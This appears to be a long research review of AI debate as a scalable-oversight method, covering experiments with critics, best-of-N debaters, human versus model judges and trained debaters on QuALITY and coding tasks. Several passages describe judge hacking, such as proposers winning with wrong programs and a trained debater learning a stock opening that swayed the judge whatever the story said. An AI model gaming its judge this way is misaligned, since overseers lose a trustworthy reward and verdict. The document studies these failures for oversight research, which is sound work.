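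Two of their transcripts show the difference. In one, a program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes added up to s. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the program rejected only totals below n. Without a critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge reran the sample inputs and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the smallest possible total was 5, and rejected the program. In the other, a gpt-oss debate, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when n = 0. The judge wrongly answered that the program handled this case separately, and accepted it with 99% confidence.

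The explanation is plausible, but it rests on five pairings, and in each one the two conditions were either both met or both unmet. The experiment therefore can't show whether a good critic would help a judge that doesn't check, or how much a mediocre critic would help a careful judge.

The size of the gain also depends on how badly the judge does alone. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, the gain shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. When they also used the simpler prompt, it fell to 1.9 points and was no longer significant. The gain shrank because consultancy's macro-F1 rose from 69% to 82%, while debate's stayed between 83% and 85% in all these versions. The critic was mostly making up for the judge's weaknesses. Scalable oversight needs critics that do this, but the 14-point gain is specific to one judge with one prompt.

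Rebuttals added nothing measurable. When Elasky and colleagues removed everything after the critic's opening statement, the judge reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases on the three successful pairings. Anyone who only wants to label answers can therefore use one critique instead of a longer debate. They explicitly left open whether rebuttals are useful in training, where longer exchanges might give a model more varied behaviour to learn from. The prime-counting game, for example, depends on its later turns, each of which narrows the dispute. Prompted models have never earned a reward for narrowing a dispute in this way, so their rebuttals may be weak evidence of what trained models could do.

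The critic's incentives would also change in training. The instructions for the programming debates described a collaborative review in which the critic could win by agreeing with a correct solution. In the original zero-sum game, the critic has no reason to concede. Even the collaborative critics objected to a correct program in 3.0% to 10.7% of the code debates, usually because they traced the program incorrectly. These false objections are far more common than the one-in-10,000 trick in the Russell example, so they would appear from the start of training and be reinforced whenever the judge believed them.

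### People and models as judges

Most of these judges were models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges with human judges on 100 pairs of statements about science and technology. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one is that it funded exploratory research and then lost interest. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended an assigned statement for three rounds. Judges chose a statement before and after the debate, so the experiment could record which of them changed their answers.

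The study collected 507 human judgments across five conditions. Its main result comes from the 92 people who answered a question, read a debate alone, and then answered the question again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Of the 54 people who first chose the wrong statement, 19 switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who first chose the right statement abandoned it.

The 80 judges in the consultancy group changed their minds just as readily as those in the debate group, but in both directions. Of the 39 who began with the wrong answer, 16 switched, as did 18 of the 41 who began with the right one. Accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. The debate group's final accuracy was nine percentage points higher than the consultancy group's, but groups this small could easily differ that much by chance, so the evidence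 that debate helped people comes from the changes within the debate group.

Model judges gave mixed results. These are the figures for models that answered without any instructions about what to believe, with people included for comparison:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
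| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

In another set of experiments, Carro and colleagues instructed half of the model judges to hold a true general belief about the topic and half to hold a false one, such as that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Debate then significantly improved the accuracy of two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 50.3% to 60.1%) and GPT-4o (from 53.8% to 60.9%). Claude Sonnet 4's overall accuracy hardly changed, because it rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief but fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. Debate therefore strengthened whatever that model already believed. The paper's title is broader than its results, since some models did benefit.

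### Does the warning about automated training follow?

Carro and colleagues conclude that their results raise concerns about fully automated training, in which a weaker model judges the debates and no person is involved. They did not train any models, so they inferred this from how judges responded to prompted debaters.

Part of it is well supported, since a judge that debate confuses will reward the wrong arguments. After reading the debates, Gemma 3 4B chose the true statement slightly less than half the time, so training on its verdicts would initially favour the false side. Of the very weak judges in other studies, Gemma 7B did worse with debate on the text-only tasks in the 2024 DeepMind study, and Qwen3-4B gained nothing from a critic in the programming debates. Claude Sonnet 4's behaviour under a false belief is also a bad sign, because training can average out random errors, but a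 debater can learn to exploit an error that always points the same way.

The comparison with people is less convincing, because the quality of a reward depends on how accurate the final verdicts are. Debate improved people more than it improved most models, but people finished at 57.6%, below every commercial model in the table, including the ones that debate made worse. On these questions, Claude Sonnet 4, at 79%, would supply a better reward than the human participants. Debate lowered its accuracy, which is a reason to let it judge without the debate rather than replace it with people. However, the models' advantage probably comes from having seen the facts in training, so it might disappear on questions where the judge really knows less than the debaters.

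Another limitation of the experiments with induced beliefs is that judges were told to answer from an assigned perspective, but also to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some judges may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to recognise a good argument. Judges in a real training run would not be told to answer from an assigned perspective.

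The largest assumption is that the judge's initial accuracy indicates its later accuracy. A judge can become more or less reliable as the debaters change. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that a fixed model judge stayed reliable for much longer when a critic trained alongside the proposer than when the proposer trained alone. Assigning sides adds to the uncertainty, since half of the arguments in Carro and colleagues' debates had to support a false statement.

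This uncertainty also applies to the encouraging result for human judges. Claude Opus 4.5 had not trained against these judges and did not know what they believed. Carro and colleagues say their results concern average performance, not the worst case an adversary could find. Training a debater on human verdicts would push it toward those worst cases. The study therefore gives good reason to test a model judge before using it in training, but it is weak evidence that human judges would withstand trained debaters better than model judges would.

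### The reward signal at the start of training

The best reason to experiment with prompted debaters is that this tests the reward signal that training would start with.

Suppose a proposer gives the correct answer with probability p. The judge accepts correct answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, and acceptance earns a reward of 1. The expected reward is pa + (1 − p)b. If training adjusts the log-odds of the correct answer, the gradient is

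p(1 − p)(a − b)

The difference a − b therefore determines how strongly the first updates push the proposer towards correct answers. If it is zero, they don't push the proposer either way, and if it is negative, they push it towards incorrect answers.

This difference can be estimated from the results of Elasky and colleagues. With Qwen3.5-122B as proposer and Qwen3.5-35B as judge, about 74% of solutions were correct. Under consultancy, the judge accepted roughly 95% of the correct solutions and 61% of the wrong ones, a difference of 34 points. With a critic, it still accepted 95% of the correct solutions but only 33% of the wrong ones, a difference of 62 points. At the start of training, debate would therefore push this proposer towards correct answers about 1.8 times as strongly as consultancy would. For the gpt-oss pairing, the difference was about 52 points without a critic and 53 with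 one, so the critic would add almost nothing, though the reward would still be usable.

Debate can thus fail in two ways before training starts. The critic may add nothing to a competent judge, as in the gpt-oss case. This wastes some computing time, but the critic might still become useful during training. Debate may also leave the judge's accuracy at or below chance, as with Gemma 3 4B. Training on that judge's verdicts would be a mistake from the first step, and a few hundred prompted debates are enough to detect the problem.

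Elasky and colleagues recommend that, before anyone relies on debate, they use a small set of questions with known answers to measure whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge verifies what the critic says. In training, researchers would have to repeat this check during the run, because judge hacking by the proposer raises b and judge hacking by the critic lowers a. The check also requires known answers, which are often unavailable for the questions where people most want to use debate.

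## Studies with best-of-N debaters

Researchers have built best-of-N debaters for two reasons. Khan and colleagues wanted debaters of many different strengths, to see how a judge's accuracy changes as debaters get better at winning. Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment wanted a low-compute stand-in for self-play training, so they selected among the critic's critiques as well as the proposer's answers. In both studies, selecting for persuasiveness tended to be safer when the judge also heard an opponent. Arcadia found no clear benefit from making that opponent stronger.

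### How a scorer picks an argument

Khan and colleagues ran three-round debates on QuALITY, assigning each debater a side and hiding the story from the judge. Both debaters wrote at the same time in each round. The researchers prompted them to make their case in the first round, attack the opponent in the second and answer criticism in the third. The debaters were GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3, all far weaker than current models.

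For a best-of-16 debater, a scorer model took the debate so far with one of the 16 arguments added, and output A or B to choose an answer. The scorer was normally GPT-4-Turbo, with a prompt much like the judge's and, like the judge, no access to the story. An argument's score was the log-probability the scorer assigned to the letter for the debater's own answer.

The paper prints two candidate arguments from a debate about a story whose narrator suspects a man called Ildwar Gorb of posing as an alien to get a job. The debater has to argue that the narrator does not see Gorb as a hero. One argument scored −0.00015 (a probability of 99.98%) and the other −0.048 (95.4%). The scorer rated both as almost completely convincing, and selection depended on the small difference between them.

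Model judges also prefer longer arguments, whatever their quality, so simple best-of-N would have selected for length. Khan and colleagues therefore drew three candidates for every one they needed and rejected any shorter than 70 words or longer than 150. A best-of-16 argument could therefore take 48 samples.

They also tried critique-and-refinement, in which another model with access to the story writes several critiques of a draft argument. The scorer picks the most helpful critique, and the debater uses it to rewrite the argument. This made debaters more persuasive than a single unrevised sample did, but best-of-N worked better for the same number of model calls. Refinement also made debaters concede more often, because the critiques sometimes included requests for evidence that could not exist for a wrong answer.

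### A placeholder instead of an opponent

Both debaters write at the same time, so the scorer has to compare candidates before the opponent's argument exists. Khan and colleagues used a fixed line in its place: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong." This probably helps explain why both arguments about Gorb scored so highly, since almost any argument with a real quotation beats that line.

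Suppose the debater defending "losing his mind" in the Russell example has two candidate arguments. One relies on a misleading quotation and persuades the scorer 90% of the time against the placeholder, but only 30% of the time once an opponent quotes the next sentence of the story. The other makes a more modest claim and persuades the scorer 75% of the time against the placeholder and 50% against a real reply. Best-of-N picks the misleading argument because it scores candidates against the placeholder. In training, the modest argument would receive a higher reward, because the reward would come after the opponent had replied.

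The later rounds reduce this problem a little, because the scorer is then given the opponent's earlier arguments. But it is never given a reply to the argument it is scoring. Khan and colleagues describe their final matches as self-play, and two copies of the same debater do argue against each other in them. The selection itself was not self-play, because it optimised arguments against a judge without testing how well they held up against the other copy's replies.

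### Measuring persuasiveness

To compare debaters, Khan and colleagues used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the expected win rate of the first is

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Claude 2.1 without selection was assigned a rating of zero. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 had a rating of 141 across three model judges, so it would be expected to beat that baseline in 69% of debates. The ratings came from a tournament of 20 debaters, which combined the four models with different amounts of selection and refinement. The tournament had 40 pairings on 291 questions, and both debaters in each pairing argued both sides. A rating measures how often a debater persuades the judge, and researchers can calculate it without knowing which answers are correct.

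The win rates show how much selection achieved. GPT-4-Turbo scored the candidates, but all three models judged the resulting debates:

| More heavily selected debater and its opponent | GPT-4-Turbo judge | Claude 2.1 judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best-of-16 against a single sample | 77.4% | 72.8% | 64.3% |
| Claude 2.1, best-of-4 against a single sample | 59.9% | 58.5% | 54.9% |
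| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 against best-of-4 | 53.4% | 52.4% | 53.4% |

The selected arguments also won with judges that were not used to select them, so their advantage did not come only from quirks of the scorer. The margins were usually smaller with those judges, though weaker judges also distinguished less between good and bad arguments in general.

Best-of-N selection raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's rating a lot, but GPT-4-Turbo's rating hardly changed between 4 and 16 samples and did not improve with 32. The choice of model predicted a debater's rating better than the amount of selection did. This makes the ratings harder to interpret as evidence about training, because a highly rated debater may be a more capable model that understands the story better, whereas training optimizes a single model to win.

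### Accuracy against persuasiveness

Khan and colleagues next had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions, and compared the judges' accuracy with the debater's persuasiveness rating. Accuracy rose with the rating for all three model judges. Khan and colleagues plot this as fitted lines but do not give numerical slopes.

The separate ratings for each side explain the rise. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings, so when two copies of a strong debater met, the copy with the correct answer won more often. The same upward trend appeared among best-of-N versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo alone, so the trend did not depend on the weakest model.

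With GPT-4-Turbo best-of-16 as the debater, the accuracy figures were:

| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate | Full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% |

Debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between a GPT-4-Turbo judge that saw only the question and one that read the story. The 89% accuracy for people with the full story comes from Pang and colleagues. It is probably too low for this experiment, because Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with no time limit had answered correctly.

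Debates judged by GPT-4-Turbo had more accurate verdicts when the arguments were selected using the judge's own preferences than when GPT-4-Base, a version of the model without chat training, picked them. The link between accuracy and persuasiveness was also stronger. This is encouraging, because training would also use the judge's own preferences. But each argument was chosen from at most 32 samples, and overfitting often does damage only under stronger optimisation.

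Models trained to be honest sometimes conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, which makes a judge look more accurate than it is. Khan and colleagues therefore used debaters' ratings instead of judge accuracy to improve their prompts, since a debater that concedes loses and its rating falls. They still warned that their results might not carry over to deceptive models.

The positive results also depended on the hidden story. In earlier tests on ten benchmarks, where a GPT-4 judge had the same information as the GPT-4 debaters, debate did worse than the best single-model method on every benchmark except TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. GPT-4 debaters did not help a Claude 2 judge either. *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters* later reported a more positive result for a weaker judge, GPT-3.5, whose accuracy rose with the debaters' Elo ratings after it was fine-tuned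 on debates between best-of-4 GPT-4o debaters. Without that fine-tuning, none of the debaters made the judge more accurate than it was without reading a debate.

### Why the consultancy line slopes down

Consultancy showed the opposite trend. As N increased, consultants persuaded the judge more often and the judge became less accurate. Persuasiveness increased most for consultants that defended wrong answers. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models were already good at defending correct answers, so optimisation had more room to improve their defence of wrong ones.

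Part of this decline is unavoidable arithmetic. Suppose the judge accepts a consultant's answer with probability c when it is correct and w when it is wrong. Half the consultants defend each kind of answer, so

win rate = (c + w)/2

accuracy = (c + 1 − w)/2

Once the consultant's win rate exceeds 50%, accuracy can be no higher than 150% minus the win rate. At a win rate of 70% the limit is 80%, and at 90% it is 60%. If a judge always believes the consultant, its accuracy is 50%.

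In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, co-author of the later training study with Arnesen and Rein, says that the judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. The 54% accuracy was therefore already near the maximum possible, and a more persuasive consultant could only lower that maximum. When two copies of a model debate, one must lose, so their average win rate stays at 50% and doesn't limit accuracy in this way. The downward slope is good evidence that this judge was too trusting when it heard only one side, but weaker evidence that selection made the consultants more deceptive.

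Michael adds that the upward trend for debate held in the later study, which used a calibrated judge and debaters that had been trained.

### What people's verdicts add

Khan and colleagues also collected 953 judgments from 21 people on 47 questions. People were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, whether or not they could ask the models questions between rounds. Asking questions did not improve their accuracy in debates, even though they could steer the debate towards whatever they were unsure about.

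The people were also better calibrated than the model judges, which were overconfident. Keeping only the debate verdicts in which people were at least 75% confident left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. Training could give uncertain verdicts less weight, although debaters would then have an incentive to make judges confident.

When people chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was usually because the debater with the right answer made a weak case. In 67% of these errors, that debater had chosen its quotations poorly, and in 26% it had not answered its opponent properly. The story often contained a sentence that would have settled the question, but the debater never quoted it. Training might fix this, since finding that sentence wins debates, but it might equally teach the other debater to draw attention away from it.

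There is little evidence that selection helps human judges. In a separate experiment, people judged debates by two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16. They were less accurate than with GPT-4 debaters, as the trend for model judges would predict. But they were about equally accurate with both weaker debaters, although model judges had rated the Claude debater 139 points higher, which suggests that people and models find different arguments persuasive.

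Across the pilot experiments and the final test, human judges were 86% to 92% accurate in debates they could not interrupt. The first pilot used GPT-4 with no selection, and the final test used GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16. Each experiment used different questions, so small differences in accuracy mean little, but any effect of selection on human judges was too small to stand out.

### Selection for both players

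The procedure at Arcadia Alignment replaces the placeholder with real critiques, and uses proposer accuracy as its main measure. For each question, the procedure has five steps:

1. The proposer writes N solutions.
2. The critic writes M critiques of each solution.
3. The judge reads each solution with one critique and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the solution is correct. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".
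4. For each solution, best-of-m selection favours the critiques that produce the lowest scores. The average score under this selection becomes the solution's value.
5. Best-of-n selection favours the solutions with the highest values. Proposer accuracy is the total probability that this selection gives to correct solutions.

The capital letters are the pool sizes, and the lowercase letters n and m set how hard each player optimises. Applying the single-player formula to each pool gives the probabilities for any n and m. As n and m grow, the result approaches the solution with the highest score after its most damaging critique. That score is max over a of min over c of J(a, c), where J(a, c) is the judge's score for solution a given critique c.

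Here is an invented example with two solutions and two critiques of each:

| | Correct solution | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Score without a critique | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Score after its first critique | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Score after its second critique | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Value with m = 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Value with m = 2 | 0.65 | 0.30 |

With n = 2, the proposer draws two solutions from the pool, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one with the higher value. It gets the pool's higher-valued solution 75% of the time. Without a critic, the wrong solution has the higher value, so proposer accuracy is 25%. Picking at random would give 50%, so optimising against this judge makes the proposer less accurate.

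Adding a critic that does not optimise (m = 1) makes each solution's value the average of its two scores. The correct solution now has the higher value, and proposer accuracy rises to 75%. With m = 2, the critic uses the more damaging critique three times in four. The wrong solution's value is then 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.30, and the correct solution's is 0.65. Accuracy stays at 75% because the correct solution already had the higher value with m = 1.

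A stronger critic changes the result only if it changes how the solutions rank. Suppose the scores after the two critiques were 0.75 and 0.65 for the correct solution, and 0.95 and 0.50 for the wrong one. With m = 1, the wrong solution leads by 0.725 to 0.70. With m = 2, the correct one leads by 0.675 to about 0.61, and proposer accuracy rises from 25% to 75%.

This is a reason to expect the procedure to understate the effect of a stronger critic in training. In the table, moving from m = 1 to m = 2 widens the gap between the two solutions from 0.20 to 0.35. The wider gap does not affect best-of-n selection, but it would make the first gradient updates push the proposer towards the correct solution about 1.75 times as strongly.

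A rebuttal adds a layer to the tree. The proposer writes R replies to each critique, and selection favours replies that raise the judge's score. This step comes before the selection of critiques and then of a solution. Arcadia Alignment used pools of 50 solutions, 50 critiques per solution and 20 rebuttals per critique. That took about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500 per question with Claude Sonnet 4.6, while judging cost about $3. A further turn with 20 samples would have added about a million calls per question.

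### What happened to proposer accuracy

The main experiments used 28 questions from LiveCodeBench (competitive programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (an earlier, easier version of the grid puzzles described above) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in the formal language Lean). Arcadia Alignment picked questions that Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in more than 5% but no more than 60% of attempts, to leave room for improvement. It repeated the experiments with GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2 as debaters. The judges were Qwen3.6-35B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma 4 12B, which are weaker models with public weights. The prompts forbade the critic to concede that a solution was correct, and the proposer to concede a flaw when rebutting the critic.

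Selecting against the judge alone raised proposer accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the ARC puzzles. But on the programming problems, it led to judge hacking, in which the proposer won more often but was correct less often as n increased.

Adding a critic reversed this on the programming problems, where the proposer won less often and was correct more often. The critic also reduced judge hacking on the Lean theorems. Letting the critic choose the best of 10 critiques made almost no further difference on any of the three tasks.

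Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and the puzzles. On the Lean theorems, it lowered accuracy and raised the proposer's win rate, so the rebuttals there mostly helped convince the judge that wrong proofs were correct. Optimising the rebuttals gave no clear additional benefit on any task.

The gains on the first two tasks seem to conflict with the finding by Elasky and colleagues that rebuttals made no measurable difference. The critics' instructions may explain the discrepancy. The critic in the Elasky study could agree with a correct solution, whereas the critic at Arcadia Alignment had to attack every solution. Each correct solution at Arcadia therefore received a false objection, which the proposer could answer in a rebuttal.

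Extra rounds might raise accuracy just by giving the models more text to work through a problem. To test this, Arcadia Alignment gave a proposer with no critic as many thinking tokens as the longest critique and rebuttal combined. The proposer's accuracy improved, but debate still did better on programming and ARC. Extra thinking did better than debate on Lean, so a proposer may just need more thinking tokens for formal proofs.

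The main pattern held in two other checks. One used 30 questions chosen at random from those that Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly only some of the time. The other let the Qwen judge reason before giving its verdict on the programming problems, with eight samples per debate. Reasoning helped mainly when there was no critic, and it helped less than the extra debate rounds did.

### Why a stronger critic added so little

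Results varied between questions, which the average does not show. Optimising the critic improved proposer accuracy on five of the ten programming problems, usually because a selected critique contained a numerical counterexample missing from the others.

One problem was to find the expected number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a tree with N arms of length M. The proposer guessed the formula NM(NM + N − 1), which gives the right answer for the sample case. In a weak critique, the critic tested N = 2 and M = 1, calculated that the answer was 6, and concluded that the formula happened to be right there too. The judge still gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. In a stronger critique, the critic calculated that the answer for the same case was 4, not 6, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

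Both critiques got the arithmetic wrong. The walk starts between two endpoints and reaches one of them in a single step. Getting from there to the other takes four steps on average, so the answer is 5. The stronger critique correctly claimed that the formula is wrong, but the judge accepted a false calculation as proof. The critique was selected because it looked like a counterexample, and the verdict happened to be right this time. A critic trained on this judge could learn to produce the same kind of calculation against correct solutions.

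On another problem, optimising the critic made the proposer less accurate. The proposer had used a search method that can miss the cheapest combination of machines for a factory. Even the strongest critique included no input on which the program failed, and its worked examples all gave the right result. When the critic cannot find a real counterexample, selection can only reward critiques for sounding more convincing.

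Arcadia Alignment leaves open whether optimising the critic helps. Without rebuttals, its effect on the programming problems was noisy or negative. With rebuttals, it seemed to help slightly once the proposer was also optimising hard, but the confidence intervals were too wide to confirm this. The questions may also have been too easy, because an ordinary critic had already brought the proposer close to its highest possible accuracy on some tasks. A stronger critic might matter only after the proposer has learned to beat an ordinary one. In preliminary training runs, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that frozen critics did no better than no critic.

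### How far the procedure can stand in for training

One objection to best-of-10 is that it uses about as many samples as a single reinforcement learning step, while actual training takes many steps. Arcadia Alignment replies that selection acts directly on the outputs, whereas one training step affects them only through a small change in the weights. It cites as evidence of sufficient selection pressure that the proposer's win rate rose by more than 20 percentage points and that judge hacking sometimes appeared by best-of-10.

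These are good reasons to trust the results without a critic, where the procedure reproduced the failure that researchers worry about. They are less convincing for the debates with a critic, because the proposer had not clearly begun to exploit the judge there, although accuracy was starting to level off or fall in some cases. The experiment therefore shows that an ordinary critic protects the judge from mild optimisation, but not how long that protection would last in training.

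The small number of questions limits the results, and sampling noise adds to the uncertainty. In a pool of 50 solutions with n = 10, the top five receive 65% of the probability. A result for ten programming problems can therefore depend largely on about 50 solutions, five per problem. Optimising the critic likewise concentrates the probability on a few critiques. Arcadia Alignment says that its method could not detect small benefits from a stronger critic.

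The judge and the debaters also differed from those in a realistic training run. The main experiments needed judges that answered in a single word, because the probability of that word gives a fine-grained score. A judge that reasons first would have to be sampled repeatedly, and many solutions would get the same score. To save money, the debaters had no hidden reasoning, so the judge saw everything a critic tried. A critic often proposed and withdrew several flaws before it found a real one, which gave the judge good reason to doubt it. A trained critic with private reasoning could check its objections first, so these experiments may underrate critics.

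A follow-up comment on the Arcadia Alignment post offers another explanation for the weak effect of critic optimisation. Extra critiques can help in two ways. Averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques gives a steadier estimate of a solution's quality, while picking the most damaging critique makes the critic more adversarial. The comment reports that averaging helped a lot and that picking the most damaging critique added very little, except on the programming problems with rebuttals.

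The invented table shows how this can happen. If each solution receives only one random critique, the wrong solution scores 0.90 half the time and beats the correct one, so proposer accuracy is 50%. Averaging over both critiques always puts the correct solution ahead and raises accuracy to 75%, so picking the more damaging critique brings no further improvement.

In the main experiments, each solution's value was averaged over 50 critiques, even with the critic described as unoptimised. A training run would normally use far fewer critiques per solution, so each update would be less reliable than the results with that critic suggest, although the noise in individual rewards could still average out over many updates.

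## The first trained debaters, arguing assigned sides

The first two studies that trained language models to win debates both used QuALITY. They hid the story from the judge and assigned each debater an answer to defend. Radhakrishnan trained Claude 2 at Anthropic in 2023, and Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a much smaller open model at New York University in 2024. Training made the debaters more persuasive in both studies, but only the second found that the judge became more accurate as the debaters improved. Neither study tested whether a model trained this way gives better answers of its own.

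### Training Claude 2 to persuade a judge

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, each debater writes one opening statement without seeing its opponent's, so it can only predict which objections it will face. Radhakrishnan used 1,586 questions for training and held out 500 for testing.

Suppose a training step uses the Russell question. Claude 2 reads the story and writes one argument for "being lost and alone" and another for "losing his mind". The judge reads the question and both arguments and gives each answer a logit, a raw score that the model converts into a probability. If the logits are 2.0 and 1.2, the probability of "being lost and alone" is 69%. The argument for that answer gets a reward of 0.8, the difference between the logits, and the other argument gets −0.8. PPO then adjusts the weights to make arguments like the first more likely and arguments like the second less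 likely. Both adjustments change the same weights because one model wrote both arguments.

The reward doesn't depend on which answer is correct. If the judge had preferred "losing his mind", the same step would have strengthened the argument for the wrong answer. The reward has no upper limit, and a debater gains as much by moving the judge from 95% to 98% as by moving it from 50% to 73%. Radhakrishnan at first added a second reward from a preference model, which scores the general quality of a text, but found that training worked about as well without it.

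In the full version, a random share of the steps also trained the judge to name the true answer after reading both arguments. This part does require questions with known answers. Radhakrishnan's longer-term plan was to train the judge on such questions, freeze it, and then train debaters on a new task.

Training the judge also stopped an early case of judge hacking. In a reply to a reader, Radhakrishnan described initial runs without judge training, in which the debater learned a stock opening for wrong answers. It said that the correct choice might seem right at first glance, but a closer look favoured the other one. This wording swayed the judge whatever the story was about. Best-of-N selection may miss this kind of universal judge hacking.

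### What improved at Anthropic

The debaters' Elo ratings rose over 50 steps of training. Best-of-N selection also raised them, and the most persuasive debater used both, combining 50 steps of training with best-of-16. Selection would have added little if training had already found the most persuasive arguments the model could write, so the run probably stopped well short of the equilibrium that the theory describes.

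The judge also became more accurate on the held-out questions. Radhakrishnan compared it with a "blind" judge, which trained on the same questions but never saw any arguments:

| Training step | Judge that reads the arguments | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

Each figure for the first judge is an average over debaters of many strengths, so the rise reflects improvement in the judge rather than the debaters. The blind judge did not improve, which suggests that the first judge learned to read arguments better and not just to guess from the questions' wording. But the blind judge was right about two-thirds of the time, so the arguments added only 6 percentage points to accuracy at the start and 11 at the end.

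Radhakrishnan then plotted each judge's accuracy against the debaters' Elo rating, with both sides equally strong, and saw no strong effect. He suspected that the models of the time were not capable enough to show one. Accuracy depended much more on the difference in strength between the two sides, and it fell sharply when the stronger debater had the wrong answer. The judge from step 50 handled such mismatches better than the earlier judges.

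Radhakrishnan also read roughly 30 debates without knowing which version of the model had written them, and thought the debaters were learning to find better evidence. They still made serious mistakes. In one published transcript, the strongest debater correctly argues that the character Johnny is amused by an old woman, Mrs. Perkins. But it quotes the same line, in which Johnny laughs, as his reaction to two different events. The quotation passed the automatic check both times because the check only confirms that the quoted words appear in the story.

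### Branching rollouts

Arnesen and colleagues gave their debaters a second turn. Each debater wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's, then wrote a reply. The debaters were versions of Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, that had been adapted to read long texts.

The model first learned to imitate existing debates. Its examples included 564 speeches by human debaters from the study by Michael and colleagues, and 2,010 speeches by GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32 selection from the study by Khan and colleagues. The trained debaters therefore started out partly as imitations of best-of-N debaters.

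The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned on people's verdicts in 851 debates and 760 consultancies from the same two studies. About 10% of those verdicts may have been wrong. But people had also recorded their confidence, and the judge learned to give calibrated probabilities. Before fine-tuning, it was overconfident and agreed with the consultant 72% of the time. The researchers kept its weights fixed while they trained the debaters.

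To produce training data, Arnesen and colleagues used branching rollouts, in which a debate splits whenever one chosen debater speaks. Suppose the chosen debater has to defend "losing his mind":

1. It writes two different openings, and its opponent writes one.
2. Each opening starts a separate version of the debate.
3. In each version, the chosen debater writes two different replies and its opponent writes one.
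4. The judge reads the four finished debates and gives a probability for "losing his mind" in each.

Suppose the two debates from the first opening end at 62% and 50%, and the two from the second end at 44% and 36%. Each reply gets the score of its debate. Each opening gets the average score of its two debates, which is 56% for the first and 40% for the second. One branching rollout therefore gives three pairs of speeches to learn from, one of openings and two of replies.

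Both speeches in a pair defend the same answer, so a debater gains nothing from being assigned the easier side. In Radhakrishnan's setup, by contrast, an argument can earn a high reward just because its answer is easy to defend.

### The modified DPO loss

Arnesen and colleagues trained on these pairs with a variant of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that makes the better of two texts more likely relative to the worse one. Standard DPO uses only the information about which text is better. In a debate, the judge's probabilities also show by how much, and the modified loss uses this:

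L = H(P, P_θ) − α · π_θ(y_w | x)

P = σ(γ·r(y₀) − γ·r(y₁))

P_θ = σ(β·[log(π_θ(y₀|x)/π_ref(y₀|x)) − log(π_θ(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x))])

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the prompt, including the story and the debate so far, and y₀ and y₁ are the two speeches.
- r is a speech's reward, which is the judge's average probability for the debater's side in the debates that contain it.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability.
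- γ sets how strongly a difference in reward counts as a preference. It was 7 for debate and 10 for consultancy.
- P is the target, meaning how strongly the model should prefer y₀ to y₁.
- π_θ is the model in training, and π_ref is the fixed reference model that it starts from.
- β, set at 0.5, controls how far the model may move away from the reference.
- P_θ is the preference that the model's current probabilities imply.
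- H is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when P_θ equals P.
- y_w is the speech with the higher reward, and α, set at 0.005, gives a small bonus for making it more likely.

The paper prints a plus sign before the last term. Training minimises the loss, so the term needs a minus sign to serve its stated purpose of making the better speech more likely.

For the two openings above, the rewards differ by 0.16, so the target is σ(7 × 0.16), or 75%. Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so P_θ is 50%. Leaving aside the small bonus, the loss for this pair is lowest when the ratio of the first opening's probability to the second's has grown to about 9 times its starting value. For the replies that scored 44% and 36%, the target is only 64%. Standard DPO would set every target at 100%, so it would push equally hard on small and large differences.

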